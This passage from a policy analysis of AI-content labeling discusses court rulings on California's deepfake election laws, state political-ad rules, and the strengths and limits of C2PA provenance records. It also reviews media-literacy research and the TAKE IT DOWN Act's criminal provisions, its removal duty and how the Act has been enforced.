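Courts have since tested two California laws from 2024. Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", sued over both. The satirical site The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble also brought challenges.

Assembly Bill 2655 required platforms to label deepfakes, among other duties. In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that the bill conflicts with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The ruling did not decide the free-speech question and protected only X and Rumble, as Legal Newsline reported. The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) is therefore wrong to report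 that both laws were struck down on constitutional grounds.

Assembly Bill 2839 targeted people who spread deceptive election content. It allowed lawsuits against anyone who posted or reposted such content and required labels on satire and parody, according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). The same U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had already issued a preliminary injunction. The court accepted that the state had a valid interest in protecting elections, but found the law too broad and preferred that people answer false speech with true speech (counter-speech).

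On August 29, 2025, Judge John Mendez permanently blocked the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he thought it both censored and compelled speech. Mendez accepted that deepfakes arguably threaten elections but wrote that the state could not defeat them "through censorship or legislative fiat" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

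A federal court has also permanently blocked Hawaii's election deepfake law on First Amendment grounds. The law firm Wiley, in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to missing exemptions for satire. That explanation is too simple for California, because AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a label, and the compelled label was part of the legal problem. Hawaii has since passed a law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*.

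None of this shows that the Center's reasoning was right. The California rulings rest on free speech and platform immunity, while the Center argues that AI disclosure is arbitrary and would confuse voters. Its filing and testimony do not discuss AB 2655, AB 2839 or the Hawaii law. The California wording they recommend comes from an earlier section of the Elections Code.

### Would the Center's own rule survive?

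Section 230 should not be an obstacle, because the Center's rule would regulate campaigns, not platforms. The outcome of a First Amendment challenge is harder to predict, but the rule is narrower than AB 2839 in ways that should help. It applies only to political organizations, so Kohls and his followers could keep posting and sharing. It also applies only when the organization knows what it is distributing. Obvious parody should also fall outside the rule because it deceives nobody, although the Center does not include an explicit exception for parody by campaigns.

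But AB 2839 also used the term "materially deceptive", and a court still blocked it. The Center's rule still depends on what an ad says. It covers fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flatter one, so it could be challenged as viewpoint discrimination. Limiting the rule to political organizations protects ordinary people but also singles out certain speakers.

The rule's survival would depend largely on how a court classified the notice. McAllen and Shimek point to *No on E v. Chiu*, in which the federal appeals court for California upheld a disclaimer that would have filled 35% of a printed campaign ad. Courts usually review such disclaimers less strictly than bans. But that disclaimer named the ad's sponsor and top donors, which does a campaign little harm. The Center's notice would make a campaign declare its own message fake, which is closer to the compelled speech FIRE objects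 to. The rule has a better chance than AB 2839 had, but a court could still strike it down.

### What the states require

In August 2024, the FCC counted 11 states with laws on deepfakes in political ads. Axios, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, now counts 29 states with such laws in effect, plus two where courts have blocked them. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require disclosures. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* describes another approach in Montana and Virginia, where people can sue over AI imitations of themselves much as they would over misuse of a trademark.

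State laws differ on whether a disclaimer is required for deception or for the use of AI, the point the Center cares about most. According to McAllen and Shimek's survey, Florida and North Dakota base their disclaimer requirements on a campaign's use of AI. Washington's law protects an ad that carries the notice "This (image/video/audio) has been manipulated", and Michigan's notice must state that the speech or conduct did not occur. Indiana requires a disclaimer on "fabricated media" that inaccurately depict a person without consent, if a reasonable viewer would not notice the alteration. These three laws are fairly close to what the Center wants. Minnesota's law is further from it because it expressly excludes fakes that depend on a human impersonator's skill.

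### Deepfakes in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

The Center's rule would not have covered many of the best-known fakes of 2024. In January, a robocall using a copy of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid $150 for the audio. The call did not attack Biden's reputation or ask anyone to vote against him, and it is unclear whether a lone consultant counts as a political organization. New Hampshire's existing ban on voter suppression fits the offense better than a disclosure rule does. The FCC's proposal would not have applied either, because it did not cover phone calls.

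Donald Trump shared AI images that falsely suggested he had Taylor Swift's support. The Center's wording does not seem to cover these images, because they helped a candidate instead of hurting one. Russian military intelligence reportedly paid for deepfakes aimed at Kamala Harris's campaign, including fake audio of Barack Obama, and no state disclosure law would have deterred the Russians. The rule fits better when one campaign attacks another. Governor Ron DeSantis's campaign included fake pictures of Trump hugging Dr. Anthony Fauci in an attack on Trump's pandemic record. Under the Center's rule, the campaign would have had to disclose that the pictures were fake.

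The best evidence that a disclaimer law can change a campaign's behavior comes from Indiana. In 2024 Mike Braun, then a senator running for governor, aired an ad that showed his opponent's supporters holding signs reading "NO GAS STOVES!" The signs were fake, and the ad lacked the disclaimer that a new state law required. McAllen and Shimek report that the campaign replaced the ad with a labeled version after journalists asked about it. The law gave the press a requirement to cite, but the case does not show whether the label changed what voters believed. The label experiments do not show this either, since none of them tested the Center's wording on a real campaign ad.

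In 2026 AI became a routine campaign tool. Besides the Talarico ad, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions deepfake videos that put Representative Thomas Massie in an invented relationship with two Democratic congresswomen, and Spencer Pratt's videos of himself saving Los Angeles as Batman. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, released one in which he fights crime and rescues a cat, according to OPB (2026). A rule triggered by AI would require labels on the superhero videos as well as the deceptive ones, although hardly anyone would mistake the superhero videos for real footage. Oregon requires campaigns to disclose AI manipulation, but in July its election officials were still working out whether one campaign's AI video had needed a disclaimer.

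## Provenance standards, digital literacy and targeted laws

Instead of labeling mandates, Lisinska and Castro want governments to encourage voluntary provenance labels on all digital content, run digital literacy campaigns, and use laws aimed at particular harms. The labels they have in mind are C2PA's signed records, which are often easier to remove from a file than the watermarks they criticize.

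### A news photo's record

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera computes a hash, a short code that would change if the image data changed. It puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the device, time and place, and signs the manifest with a secret key. It also attaches a certificate from an organization that vouches for the key.

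An editor then crops the picture and lightens the shadows. Editing software that supports the standard records both changes in a second manifest that links to the camera's manifest, then computes a new hash and signs the result. The newspaper can add its own signature when it publishes the photo. A reader who opens the file in a checking tool sees this history. The tool recomputes the hash, verifies the signatures and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. If somebody has painted an extra boat into the water without updating the record, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

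Next, a reader posts the photo on a social network. The platform compresses it and drops the metadata, so people see the flood picture without its history. Compression also changes the image data, so the platform would have had to add and sign a new manifest rather than just keep the old one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most upload routes strip the credentials, so a manifest is evidence when it is present, but its absence shows nothing about an image's origin.

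A publisher can guard against this by storing a copy of the manifest and hiding a watermark in the photo that software can use to find the copy. The EU's Code of Practice pairs signed metadata with watermarks for much the same reason. But this fix depends on watermarking, which the Center considers too fragile to require.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows whose key signed the record and that nobody has altered the record since. It guarantees less about the picture itself. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the C2PA specifications guarantee detection of changes only to certain parts of a file. Changes to parts in an "exclusion range" do not set off the check. The paper adds that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity" and that some of its advocates have oversold it.

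Lisinska and Castro also overstate what a signature proves. They write that people who see signed government content "would know that it has not been manipulated by a third party". The signature on the flood photo does not show that the caption names the right town, or that the photographer did not stage the scene. Someone could point the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood and get a valid signature. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) also goes too far when it describes the cryptography as assurance that the signed information is accurate, because a camera whose clock has the wrong date will sign the wrong date.

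Signatures are more useful when readers already know and trust the signer, which is why official publications are the Center's best example. If a health ministry signs everything it publishes, a journalist who receives a suspicious announcement in its name can check for the signature. This works even if few others use C2PA, as long as the journalist can get the original file.

### Why the Center accepts removable metadata

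People can remove C2PA metadata as well as watermarks, so the objection to basing policy on watermarks would seem to apply to metadata too. Lisinska and Castro reply that the harm depends on which content loses its label. They argue that harmful content without a label may fool people into believing it, but that removing labels from safe content "poses minimal harm to people".

The argument is partly about incentives. A voluntary scheme relies on honest publishers who want to keep their marks, but a mandate has to keep marks on fakes whose makers want to remove them. If the flood photo loses its credentials, its readers are no worse off than before C2PA existed, but people who have learned to look for AI labels may take a fake that has lost its label for a real photo.

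But this assumes that readers will not treat a missing record as a sign that a photo is fake. Whether they should depends on how common the records are. Suppose 1,000 pictures of the flood circulate online, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and none of the fakes has valid credentials.

| Genuine photos that keep their credentials | Genuine photos without credentials | Fakes without credentials | Chance that a photo without credentials is fake |
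|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

At 5% adoption, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake, since 10% of all the pictures were fake to begin with. The Center is right that losing a label does little harm here, but the scheme also does little to expose fakes. At 95%, a sensible reader would distrust any photo without credentials, including the 45 genuine ones. The Center's answer therefore gets weaker as C2PA spreads, even though the Center wants it to spread. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* identifies the same difficulty. To deter people from stripping metadata, a checker would have to treat its absence as suspicious, and that requires credentials on practically everything.

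Missing provenance records are most likely to harm witnesses who cannot safely identify themselves. Someone who films soldiers firing on a crowd may have an old phone that does not support C2PA, or may delete the metadata because the time, place and device it records could lead the authorities to them. A government could then point to the missing record and call the video an AI fake. Lisinska and Castro do not discuss this form of the liar's dividend, in which the harm from a missing label is far from minimal.

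Better design can reduce the risk. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google manages the certificates on its Pixel 10 phones so that nobody can use them to link pictures to each other or to the person who took them. This makes the signature safer, but a recorded location or the view from a window can still identify a witness. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* covers forgery and missing signals as well as identity. Addressing one of these problems can worsen another, because a record with more detail about its source is easier to believe but more dangerous to publish.

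A voluntary scheme at least lets witnesses opt out. California's 2028 rule for new cameras and phones does too, but witnesses who do not know the provenance feature is on by default could publish more information than they intend.

### Cameras, platforms and governments

In October 2023, Leica released the M11-P, the first consumer camera with C2PA built in. Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Google's Pixel 10, announced in 2025, signs every photo taken with its camera app. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes this as the moment provenance reached "millions of people". The Initiative promotes the standard, and people whose phones have the feature do not necessarily check credentials.

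Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, by contrast, added C2PA metadata only to pictures with AI edits, an approach PetaPixel called "extremely misguided". Samsung had turned a standard for all content into an AI label. The Center blames labeling laws for this kind of division between AI and human work, but Samsung introduced it voluntarily.

The biggest practical problem with the Center's voluntary scheme is that platforms still rarely keep a photo's provenance record when it is uploaded, though some are adding ways to check credentials. If California's coming ban on knowingly stripping provenance data works, a mandate will have fixed that problem. The Center could accept such a rule without giving up its main objection, since the rule protects records on both human-made and AI-made content.

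There is little evidence of government adoption. Adobe (2024) describes the US Defense Department's use of Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA records, as a way for officials to communicate with the public more reliably. The Center recommends this kind of use. Adobe has an interest in promoting the credentials because it builds them into its own products.

### What literacy campaigns can teach

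Credentials do not help readers who have never heard of them, so Lisinska and Castro also recommend digital, AI and media literacy campaigns for all ages. The campaigns would teach people to judge whether content is authentic, recognize provenance information and understand the limits of verification tools. They would also teach people where to get help if they find a deepfake of themselves, how to watch for AI-assisted phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), and how to use AI properly in schoolwork. Technology companies and media platforms would help run the campaigns. Lisinska and Castro cite no evidence that such campaigns work.

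*A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested tips for spotting false news, modeled on a campaign that had reached people in 14 countries. The researchers showed the tips to a randomly chosen group, then asked all participants to rate the accuracy of headlines. The tips widened the gap between ratings of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated people in India. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the United States, but not in India. In a mostly rural part of northern India, the tips had no effect.

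The tips also made people rate mainstream headlines as less accurate, although the effect on false headlines was larger. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect in *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism*. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Someone who mostly reads accurate news could end up worse informed. The Center objects to AI labels because they may make people distrust accurate content, and it should worry about literacy campaigns for the same reason.

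Training people to spot AI fakes by eye looks less promising still. In *Training Human Super-Recognizers' Detection and Discrimination of AI-Generated Faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues taught people to look for rendering errors, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face-recognition skills identified 31% of the fake faces without training and 51% with it. That is a large gain from a few minutes of training, but it only brings them to about the level of guessing. The researchers tested people straight after the training, so they did not measure how long the skill lasts. Newer image generators also make fewer of these errors.

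None of these experiments tested everything the Center wants taught. People can learn whom to call about a fake nude picture, or agree on a family password in case of a cloned voice, without having to judge whether something is fake. Campaigns may do more good with practical advice like this than with general warnings to be skeptical.

### Copyright law

The Center's third recommendation is to match each harm with its own remedy. Ball (2024), in *The Deepfake Challenge*, had argued for targeted state policies on deepfakes two months earlier. For misinformation in general, however, Lisinska and Castro propose no law, only literacy, provenance and voluntary action by platforms. The laws they discuss cover disclosure in election campaigns, copyright and intimate images.

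The Center for Data Innovation wants governments to enforce existing copyright and other intellectual property laws more strongly for all content. Disney and Universal relied on existing copyright law when they sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters.

A film studio can afford such a lawsuit much more easily than a freelance illustrator, and Lisinska and Castro do not explain what stronger enforcement would involve or who would pay for it. Copyright does not protect an artist's general style or the sound of a singer's voice, so better enforcement would not stop many of the imitations that artists complain about. Labels would not stop those either, but they could help with enforcement. The hidden mark that California requires identifies the company and system behind a picture, which an illustrator would want to know before deciding whom to sue.

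### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Lisinska and Castro recommend "creating and enforcing anti-revenge porn laws that cover fake media" to address fake sexual images. Congress passed such a law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19. In a statement that does not mention the Center, its parent organization, ITIF (2025), called the bill "an important step forward" and said it would not limit access to other lawful content.

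The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries" made with AI or other technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). When the images show an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the images are not a matter of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime, though the maximum sentence is lower if the images are fake.

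This is close to technology-neutral. A person who makes a fake nude with ordinary photo-editing software faces the same penalty for publishing it as someone who used AI, and prosecutors do not have to show that a label was missing.

The Act also gives platforms a duty the Center had not asked for. Websites and apps that mainly host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this requirement since May 19, 2026. Platforms that break it risk civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

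It is unclear whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The criminal provisions list intimate images and digital forgeries separately, but the removal provisions mention only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could read the text either way. The FTC seems to favor the broader reading, since it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes.

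### Enforcement so far

James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under the Act. He used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 AI models, and posted over 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Only the forgery charge came from the Act, which has maximum sentences far shorter than 15 years, so most of his sentence must come from the older laws. The case therefore supports the Center's confidence in existing law more than it supports the need for a new one.

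The Act made more difference in June 2026, when federal authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. The domains had carried hundreds of thousands of fake pornographic images and videos of famous women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). A judge approved the seizure after finding probable cause that the sites were violating the Act. Italian police had reported the site to U.S. authorities, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect in Nice. Visitors could tell from the domain names that the pictures were fake, so the case supports the Center's argument that a label does not prevent this kind of harm.

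The FTC began by warning platforms. In letters to the nudify sites, it told them to comply at once but did not formally find that they had broken the law. The agency also opened a complaint site, and in September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose takedown requests had gone unanswered.

### Objections to the removal duty

Most criticism concerns the 48-hour rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that small sites will not have time to check requests and will delete whatever people complain about. The Act has no safeguard against requests made in bad faith, so a politician could try to use it against satire or news reports. EFF also worries about encrypted messaging services, which cannot find images in messages they are unable to read. It would rather governments enforce and improve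 the laws that 48 states already have against sharing intimate images without consent.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's incentives favor deletion, because a platform may face a penalty for leaving an image up but is immune if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) contrasts the Act with US copyright law, under which people can contest a removal by filing a counter-notice. Congress may have left out counter-notices on purpose, to spare victims a dispute with the person who posted the images.

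The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that supports victims of online abuse, shares these concerns. It called the removal provision unconstitutionally vague and overbroad, the Associated Press reported. It warned that platforms might have to delete a journalist's photographs of a topless protest on a public street.

The Act's criminal provisions, the part that matches the Center's recommendation, are on firmer legal ground than its removal duty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld laws much like the criminal provisions, but those laws had no comparable removal duty. Platforms could also argue that Section 230 still protects them when the FTC tries to enforce that duty, since the Act does not say how the two laws interact.
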